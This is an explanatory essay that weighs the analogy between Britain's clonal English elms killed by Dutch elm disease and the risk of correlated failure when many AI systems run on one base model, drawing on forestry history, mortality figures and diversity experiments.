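# Dutch elm disease, monoculture and the risk of running many AI systems on one base model

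## The argument from elms to AI systems

Dutch elm disease is a fungal disease that elm bark beetles carry from tree to tree. The fungus behind almost all of today's cases reached Britain by accident, probably in the 1960s, and has since killed tens of millions of elms there, according to Forest Research, the government's forestry research agency. Before that, huge elms were common in the British landscape, especially as single trees in hedgerows, according to Oxford University Herbaria. In much of central and southern England, those trees were English elms. Nearly all English elms were genetic copies of one another, and the disease killed almost every mature one.

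Many AI products now share an underlying model, which makes them resemble those hedgerows in one respect. A bank's chatbot, a coding assistant and a program that screens job applications can come from three unrelated companies and still run on the same model, so a fault in that model may turn up in all three. Writers on technology call this a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, and some cite the elms as an example of what can go wrong.

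### One clone, one base model

In botany, a clone is a group of genetically identical plants that descend from one parent without seed. Gardeners make clones by rooting cuttings, and elms make their own by sending up suckers, which are shoots from the roots that can grow into trees. The English elm cannot produce fertile seed, as Dunedin City Council in New Zealand explains in a note on its specimens, so it can be propagated only from cuttings and suckers. Gil, Fuentes-Utrilla and colleagues (2004), in *Phylogeography: English elm is a 2,000-year-old Roman clone*, used molecular and historical evidence to trace the tree to a single clone.

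An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pre-training, the most expensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report reserves the term "base model" for the model this stage produces. For shared failure, a looser sense matters more, in which a base model is any trained model that many systems call directly or adapt for their own use.

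A deployed system is a product or agent in use that combines one or more models with instructions, tools, data and safeguards. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and content filters.

The simplest way to build on someone else's model is to call it directly. A company writes its own instructions and interface, then sends each request over the internet to the developer's servers, which return an answer. Every product built on that model in this way runs on the same weights. A company can also fine-tune a model, which means training its existing weights further on a particular task. For example, it might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images. The new model differs from the original but began as a copy of it, and only testing can show which of the original's faults remain.

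Companies that train their own models still build them in similar ways. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists similar internal designs, overlapping training data such as the web archive Common Crawl, and similar training methods, such as using people's ratings to steer a model's answers. Developers also use distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The resulting models are still not identical, and only systems that call the same model directly are as uniform as a clone.

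*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Apart from the companies that make those models, only Chinese developers ran models of their own. Developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, which helps explain why so few do it. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among model providers, while HubSpot's Breeze worked only with OpenAI's models. Three families, each with several versions, still provide more variety than a single clone.

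The remaining term is correlated failure, which means that failures happen together more often than they would if they were independent. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* uses the example of asking a colleague to check a document to explain the problem with AI agents that check one another. A colleague has different blind spots, and so catches more than the author would by reading the document again. Two agents on one base model may be closer to the author reading twice, and in that case their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

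### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Britain's hedgerow elms were largely one clone.
2. That uniformity is why so many of them died.
3. In general, uniform components are more likely to fail together than varied ones.
4. AI systems that run on one base model are uniform in the way that matters.
5. So running many systems on one base model raises the risk that they fail together, and diversifying lowers it.

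Botanists can settle most of premise 1 by sampling trees from many places and comparing their DNA, as Gil and colleagues did for the English elm. They also need records of which elms grew where, because British hedges also contained other kinds.

Premise 2 is harder to establish because it is a causal claim. If so many elms died because they were uniform, then a more varied population would have lost fewer trees to the same fungus and beetles. Nobody can rerun the epidemic to test this, so the evidence has to come from comparisons, above all between English elms and more varied elms that the beetles reached just as often.

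Genetic uniformity is different from susceptibility, which is how readily the disease harms a tree once the fungus arrives. A tree does not become more susceptible because the tree next to it has the same genes. English elms may have died simply because they were susceptible, in which case a hedge of a hundred genetically different but equally susceptible elms would have died as well. Dunedin City Council confuses the two when it tells readers that a lack of genetic diversity makes the trees so susceptible. Gil and colleagues suggested, more cautiously, that the prevalence of this susceptible variety may have helped the disease spread rapidly, which leaves open how many trees a mixed population would have saved.

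No single disaster can establish premise 3, the general rule about uniform components. Better evidence would come from trials that grow uniform and mixed plots side by side, and from engineers' records of backup parts that failed along with the parts they were backing up. The rule is also limited, because variety helps only against threats that some of the varieties can withstand. A pathogen that can infect many types of host may spread through a mixed stand as well.

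For AI, the argument depends mostly on premise 4, and in particular on the words "in the way that matters". Two systems can share a base model and differ in nearly everything around it. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the same problem with ordinary computers in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He observed that the Storm worm, a self-spreading malicious program, infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Machines with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings, and many escaped. Whether different instructions and filters protect AI systems equally well depends on the fault.

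The obvious test is to give many systems the same inputs and see whether those on one base model go wrong on the same ones. Interpreting the result requires knowing how much agreement to expect. If ten models all fail one exam question, they may share a flaw, or the question may be so hard that ten unrelated models would have failed it too. The central point of *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) is that agreement can be called excessive only relative to a stated baseline for independence, and for a chosen set of models and questions. Researchers usually have to infer which questions are hard from the models' own mistakes. With only a few models, they can attribute all the agreement to difficulty and miss a shared flaw.

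The harm also arises differently. Beetles carried the fungus from one elm to the next, whereas a fault in a base model is already present in every system that calls the model. If variety protects a hedge mainly by slowing the spread of disease, that finding is of little use in judging a fault that does not have to spread.

If premises 3 and 4 are true, the first half of the conclusion follows. The second half, that diversifying lowers the risk, also requires that the replacement models fail on different inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models that appear independent may still share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways.

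A higher risk of joint failure also doesn't always mean more total harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, imagine three job candidates and two firms that take turns hiring one person each by following a computer's ranking. If every ranking is equally likely and the firms share one, a given candidate ends up without a job in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, the same candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs. The chance is one in three either way, because there are always two jobs for three candidates. The comparison with elms gives the wrong answer here because elms were not competing for a fixed number of places among the survivors.

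### The earlier version, about Windows

Writers on computer security made much the same argument about Microsoft Windows in the early 2000s. In *Contagion on the Internet*, the microbiologists Wassenaar and Blaser (2002) wrote that an "electronic monoculture" had made it easier to share data but also easier for malicious programs to multiply. They noted that computers with other operating systems were usually dead ends for a Windows virus. The following year, a paper by Schneier and other security experts called software monocultures dangerous and Microsoft their largest creator.

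Writers on software monoculture often cited the Irish potato famine, but several chose elms. In Princeton CITP's *Monoculture*, the computer scientist Ed Felten compared a virus among identical programs to Dutch elm disease in a row of identical trees. OODA Loop, a security news service, summarised a report in which experts compared the Windows machines hit by the MSBlast worm in 2003 to American elms. An undated wiki page, also titled *Monoculture*, followed its example of the English elm clone with one of a company in which everyone runs Windows.

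Not everyone accepted the comparison. Mark Stamp, in Communications of the ACM's *Risks of Monoculture*, asked how valid it was. Mike Gunderloy, in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004), mentioned the elms to complain that analogies can become a comfortable way to avoid thinking. He offered a good counterexample in Apache, a program for running websites, which served more sites than Microsoft's equivalent but had suffered no similar worms. Gunderloy attributed the difference partly to shoddy Microsoft code and partly to attackers' dislike of the company. His point about the code repeats the doubt about premise 2, which is whether the trouble came from everyone having the same variety or from that variety being weak.

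Writers on AI have raised the same worry about monoculture in much the same vocabulary. Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) quotes a warning from Bommasani and colleagues that building many applications by the same methods gives strong leverage but creates "single points of failure". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same phrase for widespread reliance on a small number of models.

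### Illustration and evidence

A writer can use the elms to illustrate the claim that AI systems built on one base model fail together, or as evidence for it. If the writer already has good grounds for the claim and mentions the elms only to help readers picture it, an error in the history means finding another example but doesn't weaken the claim. A writer who offers the elms as evidence needs the history to be right, and also needs the same cause to operate in both the elms and the AI systems.

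The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) similarly distinguishes analogy as an aid to discovery from analogy as justification, while allowing that the two often blend. Counting similarities is not enough to justify a conclusion. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as", said of lines, but that gives us no reason to infer that lines 'gather in flocks' as swans do. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal link, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over. For the elms, premise 2 provides that link.

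The five steps follow the form that Aristotle described as the argument from example. In his example, the Thebans' war against the Phocians harmed the Thebans, so wars against neighbours are harmful. Thebes is a neighbour of Athens, so a war with Thebes would harm Athens. The last step is deductive, and the risk lies in generalising from one war, or one epidemic, to a rule. If the rule has other support, the example may no longer be needed. Botting (2017), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, points out that in some arguments the general claim is enough to support the conclusion, and the analogy has only suggested that claim. If plant trials and engineering records establish premise 3 by themselves, the conclusion about AI can hold even if premise 2 is false.

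Some researchers no longer rely on the comparison to agriculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, begin by comparing algorithmic monoculture to crops vulnerable to a single pathogen, then build a mathematical model of two firms choosing whom to hire. They prove that both firms can rationally adopt the same, more accurate ranking program and end up with worse hires on average than if each had used its own less accurate judgement. This loss occurs without a sudden shock, so a plant epidemic would have been a poor guide to it.

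An analogy can still be a good reason to run an experiment. Benjamin Franklin listed a dozen ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he thought they would probably attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Researchers can test AI systems fairly easily by putting the same questions to systems on one base model and to systems on several, and counting how often the systems in each group fail together.

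## What happened to Britain's elms

The first two premises are claims about history. Checking them means knowing how the disease kills an elm, and which elms it killed.

### How the disease kills a tree

Elm bark beetles tunnel into the bark of dying or recently dead elms to breed, and the fungus grows around their tunnels. The young beetles come out carrying spores and fly to healthy elms, where they feed on the twigs. The spores enter the wood through the feeding wounds. A giant elm could house 200,000 beetles, according to a 1976 newspaper report, *The beetle that is destroying Britain's landscape*.

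In spring an elm grows wide vessels to carry water up from its roots, and later in the year it adds narrower ones. Martín, Domínguez and colleagues (2021) explain in *Complexities underlying the breeding and deployment of Dutch elm disease resistant elms* that the fungus spreads through the wide vessels as yeast-like spores. Air then breaks the columns of water, and the leaves wilt. The tree plugs the affected vessels with gum and with growths called tyloses, which can wall off the fungus but also stop the water. The plugs and the fungus together kill the tree, according to Trees and Shrubs Online's *Ulmus*. A large elm can die within a few months, says Observatree, a British tree-health project, and its bark can then house the next generation of beetles.

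An elm is most vulnerable for 20 to 30 days in spring, when the beetles are also flying. Its susceptibility also varies with the weather. In eleven seasons between 1983 and 1995, researchers at one site infected English elms of a single genotype with the same set of fungal strains. Martín and colleagues report that the trees' reaction ranged from moderately resistant to highly susceptible, depending mainly on temperature and light. Genetically identical trees can therefore fare quite differently from one year to the next, although neighbours in a hedge mostly share the same weather.

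The fungus can also pass from tree to tree without beetles, through roots that have joined underground. English elms spread by suckers, so a whole row may have grown from one root system. The trees in such a row are genetically uniform and physically connected, and the connection alone lets the fungus spread between them.

### Two fungi, two epidemics

The disease appeared in north-west Europe around 1910 and is named after the Dutch scientists who identified its cause. Infested timber brought it to Britain around 1927. The fungus behind this first outbreak, *Ophiostoma ulmi*, did most of its damage there in the 1930s and then declined. Forest Research's *An epidemic of Dutch elm disease in central and southern Britain* puts the British losses at 10–40% of elms, but Forest Research elsewhere gives the same range for losses "in various European countries", so it probably reflects differences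 between countries rather than an estimate for Britain alone.

The reason the first epidemic faded is less certain. Brasier and Buck (2001), in *Rapid evolutionary changes in a globally invading fungal pathogen (Dutch elm disease)*, attribute the decline at least partly to viruses that weakened the fungus. *Complex Insect–Pathogen Interactions in Tree Pandemics* attributes it instead to the death of most of the susceptible trees. That explanation fits the English elm poorly, because many English elms survived the first epidemic, and the survivors can't have been hardier if they had the same genes as the trees that died.

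Many infected trees recovered. In the talk *Experience in the UK*, Gibbs (2016), a pathologist who joined the Forestry Commission in 1970, shows an elm with an old infection buried under several years of healthy growth. Tom Peace, who had tracked the first epidemic for the Commission, advised in 1960 leaving diseased trees standing to give them a chance to recover. He wrote that unless the disease completely changed its behaviour, it would "never bring about the disaster once considered imminent".

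By then a second, more aggressive fungus, *Ophiostoma novo-ulmi*, had been spreading for some years. It had emerged in the 1940s in two places, around Moldova and Ukraine and near the southern Great Lakes. In the 1960s diseased elm logs carried the North American form from Canada to Britain. According to the 1976 newspaper report, the timber landed at Southampton, Tilbury and Avonmouth.

Gibbs recalls that foresters at first judged the new outbreaks by Peace's forecast. According to Observatree, the delay in recognising a new fungus gave it a head start. In 1971 Gibbs set up the first survey to measure the damage. *The control of Dutch elm disease* (Burdekin and Gibbs, 1974) reports that by the end of 1972 so many elms in southern Britain were dead that felling diseased trees across the country was no longer feasible, and the main campaign ended. Most mature English elms were dead by 1980.

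This history complicates premise 2. The second epidemic was much worse than the first, although the hedgerows were about as uniform in the 1930s as in the 1970s. The change of fungus can explain that difference, but uniformity cannot. Uniformity may still have added to the losses once the new fungus arrived.

There is better evidence that uniformity harmed the fungus itself. When *O. novo-ulmi* reaches a new part of Europe, it usually spreads as a single clone. Viruses that harm the fungus pass easily between colonies that fuse, but only if the colonies are of the same compatibility type. At first they all are, and the viruses spread widely. Within a few years many new types appear, and the viruses become much rarer. Brasier and Buck infer that the viruses give new types an advantage over the original clone, and that the fungus acquires the genes for this variety from *O. ulmi*. In New Zealand,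 where they found neither viruses nor *O. ulmi*, the clone had persisted for more than a decade. If they are right, the new variety may help explain why the second epidemic has not faded as the first did.

### Counting the dead

Published counts of elm deaths in Britain range from a few million to more than 60 million, mostly because the counts date from different years and partly because they cover different things.

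The Forestry Commission surveyed the disease at the end of each summer, when its effects are easiest to see, according to Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament. The early figures cover only part of the country. The 23 million elms a minister cited in Hansard (1973) were those in the area mainly affected. The damage was concentrated, and Somerset alone had more than 500,000 dead and dying elms outside its woods, according to county figures in Hansard (1975). Later figures, in Hansard (1978) and Hansard (1982), are totals for the whole of Great Britain. The last estimate based on surveys dates from 1985, according to *Dutch Elm Disease* (Webber, 2010), a question-and-answer note from Forest Research.

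| Date of figure | Elms dead | Original number and area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1973 | 2.1 million recently dead or dying | 23 million, main affected area | Hansard |
| 1974 survey | 4.5 million | not stated | Hansard |
| 1975 survey | 6.5 million | 23 million, southern and central Britain | Hansard |
| July 1977 | 9 million, about 30% | Great Britain | Hansard |
| June 1978 | 11 million | 28–30 million, Great Britain | Hansard |
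| February 1982 | 20 million, about 66% | 30 million, Great Britain | Hansard |
| 1985 | 30 million | Britain, original number not stated | Webber |
| 2001 | 28 million | UK, original number not stated | Brasier and Buck |
| 2004 | more than 25 million | Britain, original number not stated | Gil and colleagues |

The often quoted figure of "twenty million" dead elms matches the official estimate for early 1982, but it is too low as a final toll because the disease went on killing trees. A forester quoted in Connor's *Foresters warn Dutch elm disease is back* says "more than 20 million", which is safer.

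The figures from 2001 and 2004 are lower than the one for 1985, but the total number of elms killed cannot have fallen. Nobody had surveyed the losses in between, and "more than 25 million" is consistent with 30 million.

The toll of 30 million is a little strange, because it equals the whole estimated elm population of 1970, and some of those trees were still alive in 1985. Either the original estimate was too low or the toll includes trees that grew up later. Discover Wildlife's *Everything you need to know about Dutch elm disease* gives a toll of more than 60 million for the UK since the 1970s. That is more than twice the 1970 estimate, so it probably includes a great deal of regrowth. Elms are also hard to count because several stems can share a root system.

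The share of mature trees lost is more useful for comparing epidemics. *Vectors of Dutch Elm Disease in Northern Europe* puts it at some 80–90% in the UK by the beginning of this century. All of these figures cover elms of every kind, but the finding that the trees were copies of one tree is about English elms, so it is wrong to say that the disease killed twenty million copies of one tree.

### One clone, perhaps Roman

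That finding comes from Gil and colleagues in Madrid, who examined four lineages of chloroplast DNA in elms from Spain, Greece, France, Italy and the UK, according to The Drinks Business' *Strange tales*. Chloroplasts, the parts of a plant cell that capture sunlight, have a small amount of their own DNA, which most plants inherit only from the mother. Two trees with the same chloroplast lineage may therefore be related without being clones. More tellingly, the researchers found almost no difference between the DNA of elms from Britain, Spain and Italy, according to BBC News' *English elm 'brought by Romans'*. Gil and colleagues argued that the clone could last for 2,000 years without changing because the English elm sets no seed and readily sends up new shoots from its roots.

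Researchers have proposed that the Romans took the English elm from Italy to the Iberian peninsula, and from there to Britain, to hold up grapevines. In about AD 50, the Roman writer Columella described the use of the Atinian elm for this purpose. DNA can show that trees in three countries are the same, but not who moved them or when. Historians have no record of the tree's journey to Britain, and the Roman author Pliny the Elder wrote that growers thought the Atinian elm unsuitable for vineyards because its foliage was too dense.

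Botanists also disagree about how elms in general reached Britain. R. H. Richens, who studied English elms for 25 years, thought that settlers had brought most kinds with them, in waves from the late Stone Age onwards. Eversham (2025), in *Identifying British Elms Ulmus*, finds this needlessly complicated and argues that elms could have spread naturally after the last Ice Age, as most other British plants did. Pollen in old lake mud cannot settle this, because the pollen of different elms looks the same. Natural spread is less convincing for the English elm, though, because it has no seeds and does not spread far beyond its own roots unless somebody carries a piece of it.

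Premise 1 requires only that the English elm was a clone, whether or not the Romans introduced it. Eversham also questions whether it was a clone, because DNA studies of British elms have been "patchy and limited", covering few kinds of elm and a small part of the genome. Eversham follows a classification that splits what most people call English elm into two almost identical species, which would mean the hedgerows held at least two types. The botanist Max Coleman, whom Eversham quotes, disagrees and says DNA fingerprinting has shown the English elm to be a single clone. A new project is sequencing all 62 kinds of British elm in Eversham's classification and about 20 more. Its first results show substantial differences between most of the samples, but not how much one English elm differs from another. For now the evidence favours a single clone, or something very close to one.

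Gil and colleagues suggested that the clone's prevalence may have helped the disease spread, but they had compared the trees' DNA, not their infection or death rates. Their suggestion was also more about how fast the epidemic spread than how many trees it eventually killed.

### The elms that were not English elms

Britain had several kinds of elm, not a single cultivar planted from Cornwall to Scotland. In 1974, in the middle of the epidemic, the Forestry Commission published a guide to telling them apart, because people trying to control the disease needed one. *Field recognition of British Elms* (Jobling and Mitchell, 1974) describes seven kinds and calls the population "complex and uniquely varied".

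The English elm dominated the lowlands of central and southern England. Landowners planted it in hedgerows, and much of its further spread came from suckers. Gibbs and Patch report in *Decay and Disintegration of Dead Elms* that most of the dead elms in the southern half of England and in south Wales were English elms, but that East Anglia and the east Midlands had many dead smooth-leaved elms. In north Wales, northern England and Scotland the main species was the wych elm, which grows from seed.

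East Anglia's elms were especially varied. The woodland historian Oliver Rackham, in a passage that Essex Field Club reprints, wrote that a single parish there might have its own kind of elm. Eversham reports that one Cambridgeshire wood has 29 kinds, compared with perhaps eight or nine in all of France. Such totals depend heavily on who is counting. Standard British floras since the 1950s have recognised as few as two species, while a flora published in 2018 names 62.

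Some of the other kinds are clones too. An earlier DNA study suggested that the Plot elm, a tall, narrow tree found from eastern Wales to East Anglia, is also a single clone. So Britain had a patchwork of elms, with one clone covering a very large area and others covering smaller ones. The disease reached all the main native kinds but affected them unequally, which makes it possible to compare them.

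### What survived

The disease kills the trunk of an English elm, but some of the roots survive and send up suckers. A thicket of young elms often replaces a single dead tree, Webber notes. Many small hedgerow elms also escaped the second epidemic and kept growing, sometimes because farmers looked after them but more often because nobody trimmed the hedge. Soon there were probably many tens of millions of young elms from Essex to the Welsh borders, most of them English elms. Britain probably has more elms today than before the second epidemic, according to Observatree, but few of them are large.

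The suckers have the same genes as the tree that died and are just as susceptible. Their small size protects them for a while, because beetles tend to overlook low trees and can breed only in bark of a certain thickness. Once the beetles had used up the large dead elms, their numbers collapsed, and by the late 1980s the disease had virtually disappeared from many southern areas.

The disease came back when the suckers had grown. The Forestry Commission monitored 20 plots of elms across southern England, and between 1980 and 1990 the disease killed only about 1% of the regrowing trees each year. After 1991 the losses rose sharply. Around the Commission's research station near Farnham, in Surrey, staff saw no disease from 1981 to 1987, then found two infections in 1988. By 1990 new infections were scattered across the whole area, and by 1994–95 long stretches of hedgerow elms between 3 and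 12 metres high were dead or dying.

Forest Research links the disease's return to the larger of the two main beetle species, which had died out locally for lack of thick bark and probably flew back in from parts of Britain where it had survived. The smaller species can breed in thinner branches, so it may return sooner, but it spreads the disease less effectively. The waves come about 20 years apart. Commission scientists had predicted in 1982 that the second fungus would keep returning to each new generation of elms instead of fading like the first.

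A few large elms also survived, including those in Brighton and Hove, where the council removes diseased trees promptly. Big, healthy elms elsewhere usually aren't resistant. When researchers infect cuttings from these trees, almost all prove susceptible, and Webber concludes that the parent trees probably escaped because few beetles reached them.

The variety of British elms has survived better than the big trees. Eversham visited 46 of the sites where botanists had collected the reference specimens for different kinds of elm, and found identifiable living trees of the right kind at 41. Forest Research advises keeping English elms in hedgerows trimmed, because the beetles are more likely to find the ones that stand out.

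## Whether genetic uniformity explains the losses

Premise 2 is that so many English elms died because they were genetically uniform. Britain and North America both had more varied elms to compare them with, but none of the comparisons isolates the effect of uniformity, because the trees also grew in different climates and at different densities, and differed in how strongly they attracted the beetles.

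Uniformity alone was not enough to cause a disaster, as the milder first epidemic showed. The first fungus was harder on the American elm, which grows from seed and is more genetically varied. Martín and colleagues describe the fungus as highly aggressive towards that species but moderately aggressive towards European elms. The first epidemic faded in Europe but not in North America.

The clone has also done better in some places than in others. Many large English elms still stand in Spain, although the clone is highly susceptible to the second fungus. Martín and colleagues think something in the trees' surroundings may protect them. In one stand in central Spain, a phenol-based disinfectant that farmers used for their cattle probably protected the elms. Elms that take up such chemicals through their roots build up compounds in their wood that help them resist the fungus.

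### Elms outside the clone

East Anglia comes closest to a fair test, because its smooth-leaved elms varied from one parish to the next. According to Forest Research's *An epidemic of Dutch elm disease in Cornwall and East Anglia*, the second epidemic moved markedly more slowly there, and among the Cornish elms of the south-west, than in the rest of lowland southern Britain, but it still killed most of the mature trees in both regions.

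"The majority" could mean 55% or 95%, so variety may have saved many trees. But resistance could also explain the slower spread. Webber notes that smooth-leaved elms have some resistance to the disease, and a hedge of partly resistant elms would die more slowly even if every tree were the same clone. East Anglia's elms were also less varied than trees grown from seed. Thomas, Stone and La Porta (2018) point out in *Biological Flora of the British Isles* that elms that sucker can cover large areas as one clone, so the comparison is between one enormous clone and many smaller ones.

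Thomas and colleagues put the loss of mature smooth-leaved elms at 90%. Some botanists count the English elm, a clone, as part of that species, so the figure may include it. If it does not, the more genetically varied smooth-leaved elms did only slightly better than the clone.

### Why wych elms lasted longer

The wych elm grows from seed, so each tree has its own combination of genes. Many mature wych elms survive in Scotland and north-west England, but this is weak evidence that genetic variety protects them, because a wych elm succumbs more readily than an English elm once the fungus is inside the tree. Thomas and colleagues describe a test in which researchers infected two-year-old elms from 200 clones. The fungus killed 40% of the wych elms, 35% of the European white elms and only 6% of the smooth-leaved elms. Susceptibility varied greatly from clone to clone, but no native elm was as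 resistant as the best trees that breeders had produced.

Wych elms survived despite their susceptibility. Forest Research's *An epidemic of Dutch elm disease in Scotland and north-west England* gives several reasons. Beetles much prefer to feed on other elms. Wych elms do not sucker, so the fungus has fewer joined roots to travel through. Another fungus, *Phomopsis*, quickly invades the bark of dying wych elms and competes with the beetles that would otherwise breed there. The northern climate probably also gives the beetles fewer chances to infect trees in summer, and may limit how many generations they produce a year.

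Genetic variety is not on that list. The other differences are large enough to explain the slower epidemic without it, although they don't rule out that it helped somewhat.

The beetles' preference may matter less in Scotland than further south, because most of the elms there are wych elms and the beetles have little else to choose from. In one set of choice tests, the smaller of the two main beetle species always picked wych elm over willow, beech, oak and alder. Temperature also seems to matter a good deal. Martín and colleagues report that the disease made its major advances into northern and western Britain during hotter summers, which affected when the larger beetle flew.

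Habitat is another confounder. At the height of the second epidemic, wych elms seemed more resistant than English elms. Thomas and colleagues cite a suggestion that beetles overlooked wych elms because they were rarer and stood in woods instead of open farmland. This protection did not last, and most mature wych elms outside Scotland and the uplands of northern England are now dead.

### American elms and a prehistoric collapse

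The American elm is the strongest evidence against premise 2 as stated. Towns could plant their streets with saplings dug up in the wild, so a row of street elms might contain as many genotypes as trees. *Elms Revisited* (Marcotrigiano 2017) reports that the disease had killed more than 40 million elms in the United States by 1960. That figure is a count, so it cannot be compared directly with the British percentages. Some of those trees probably died of the second fungus, which had appeared near the Great Lakes in the 1940s.

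Breeders then tested how much resistance all this variety contained. In a programme that began in the 1930s, Cornell University and the Boyce Thompson Institute raised 21,000 American elm seedlings and infected them repeatedly until 1965. Only 16 proved tolerant. A tolerant tree can be infected, but the fungus does not spread throughout it and the tree can recover. At that rate, a street of 1,000 genetically different elms would contain about one tolerant tree. Repeated injection is a harsher test than growing on a street, where some trees never encounter an infected beetle. Even so, thousands of different genotypes gave very little protection, because nearly all of them shared the same weakness.

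A tolerant clone can do much better than a varied group. Researchers grew 22 trees from cuttings of an American elm that had thrived on the National Mall in Washington since the 1930s, and infected them along with 18 ordinary American elms. The disease spread through eight of the ordinary trees and none of the copies. An avenue of those copies would be safer from this fungus than an avenue of varied seedlings.

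Marcotrigiano adds that elms in towns fared worse than elms in woodland. Towns had planted long rows of a single species, and the losses changed how tree specialists thought about monocultures. Here "monoculture" means many trees of one species growing together, whether or not they are clones. The density of susceptible trees may have caused much of the damage that people attribute to genetic uniformity.

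A much older collapse may be another case of varied elms dying in large numbers. Elm pollen fell sharply across Britain between about 5,400 and 4,800 years ago, long before the English elm is likely to have arrived. Most of Britain's elms were then probably wych elms. At Diss Mere in Norfolk, elm pollen fell by 73% in six years. Thomas and colleagues think Dutch elm disease was probably the main cause, because the decline was so abrupt and happened at about the same time across northern Europe. Others have blamed a cooling climate, or early farmers who cut elm branches to feed their animals. Remains of the larger elm bark beetle have been found in deposits from the period, but also in layers older than the decline, so they don't show whether the disease caused it.

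### What uniformity probably added

Uniformity may still have made the British epidemic worse, most plausibly by speeding it up. Gil and colleagues suggested this, and Martín and colleagues agree that the dominance of one cultivar in England and Iberia could have helped the fungus advance quickly. Thomas and colleagues, writing about the elms that held up Italian grapevines, go further and call the use of clones "a critical element" in the disease's fast spread, but none of the three groups measured the effect.

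Martín and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests how genetic uniformity could affect losses. Researchers made artificial feeding wounds in elms and put 10,000 spores into each wound. The fungus reached the wood in about 70% of cases in English elms and 30% in the Commelin elm, a hybrid of smooth-leaved and wych elm. In a hedge with equal numbers of each, the average rate would be about 50%.

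Suppose that, early in an epidemic, the number of trees each generation of beetles infects is proportional to that chance. The mixed hedge then has five new infections for every seven in a hedge of English elms. Beetles breed in dying elms, so the gap widens with each generation. By the fifth, the mixed hedge has less than a fifth as many new infections as the uniform one. A hedge of only Commelin elms would do better still, with three infections for every seven in the first generation. The mixed hedge therefore benefits because some of its trees are less susceptible, and adding a second variety as susceptible as the English elm would not help.

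The speed of an epidemic can affect how many trees it eventually kills, because people need time to respond. The disease spread too fast for the felling campaign in southern Britain to contain it, but its slower spread in Edinburgh has helped efforts to control it, according to Forest Research.

The clone also happened to be the beetles' favourite food. One unusually attractive elm in a varied hedge would have drawn beetles to itself, but in much of lowland England nearly every elm was equally attractive. Again, which genes the trees shared mattered as much as the fact that they shared them, because a clone that beetles disliked would have had the opposite effect.

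Joined roots also worsened the losses because infection through the roots can kill a tree's crown faster and more completely than infection through a beetle's feeding wound. Suckering produced both the joined roots and the genetic uniformity, so their effects are hard to separate in the field.

Uniformity probably did the most harm after the main epidemic. Wych elms usually start producing seed some years before the disease returns to them, so trees with slightly more resistance can pass it on. An experiment suggests how much this might achieve. University of Wisconsin researchers crossed American elms that had survived the disease and raised more than 3,000 offspring. After several years of growth and infection with the fungus, 530 were still alive. That proportion is far higher than the earlier programme's 16 in 21,000, although survival is a less demanding standard than tolerance and the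 tests were different.

The English elm, which sets no viable seed, has no such way to become more resistant between one wave of disease and the next.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong. Most of the elms died because a fungus arrived that could kill every major kind of elm in Britain. Uniformity probably helped the epidemic spread faster, and it left the English elm almost unable to evolve resistance afterwards. A more varied hedgerow might have kept more of its mature trees, but what happened in East Anglia suggests that it would still have lost most of them. The outcome would have depended on which varieties it contained. Spanish breeders have selected seven resistant smooth-leaved elms, though two of them may carry genes from the Siberian elm. A hedge with many trees like those would have had far more living elms in 1980.

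### Mixed and uniform populations in experiments

Premise 3, the general rule that uniform components are more likely to fail together, does not depend on elms. In biology it corresponds to the monoculture effect, the tendency of genetically uniform populations to suffer more disease than diverse ones. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, tested this effect with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They searched more than 15,000 records and found 102 usable studies, with 2,004 estimates of the effect. Each study compared populations of a single host species, and "parasite" included anything that causes infectious disease.

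| Hosts and setting | Studies | Average result with more diversity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, in experiments | 55 | 51% less parasitism | 42% to 58% less |
| Other hosts, in experiments | 24 | 18% less parasitism | 1% to 32% less |
| Natural populations, in surveys | 22 | correlation of −0.03 with parasitism | −0.21 to 0.15 |

The experiments support premise 3. The reduction for crops is still large, at 42%, when averaged more cautiously, by study instead of by individual experiment. Individual results vary a great deal, though. An earlier analysis of stem rust in wheat found 28% less disease in mixtures on average, but some mixtures had more rust than the pure stands.

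Crops should benefit more than other hosts from mixing genotypes. In many crops, a single gene can make a large difference to resistance, and researchers know enough about each cultivar before planting to include resistant ones in the mixture. The crop figure therefore shows what well-chosen mixtures can achieve, and planting different genotypes at random might achieve much less. Resistance in elms probably depends on many genes, so the crop figure is a poor guide to what a mixed hedgerow would have gained.

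The figure for other hosts is not a much better guide, because most of those experiments used invertebrates such as bees and water fleas. Only three used plants, and none of them found a large benefit.

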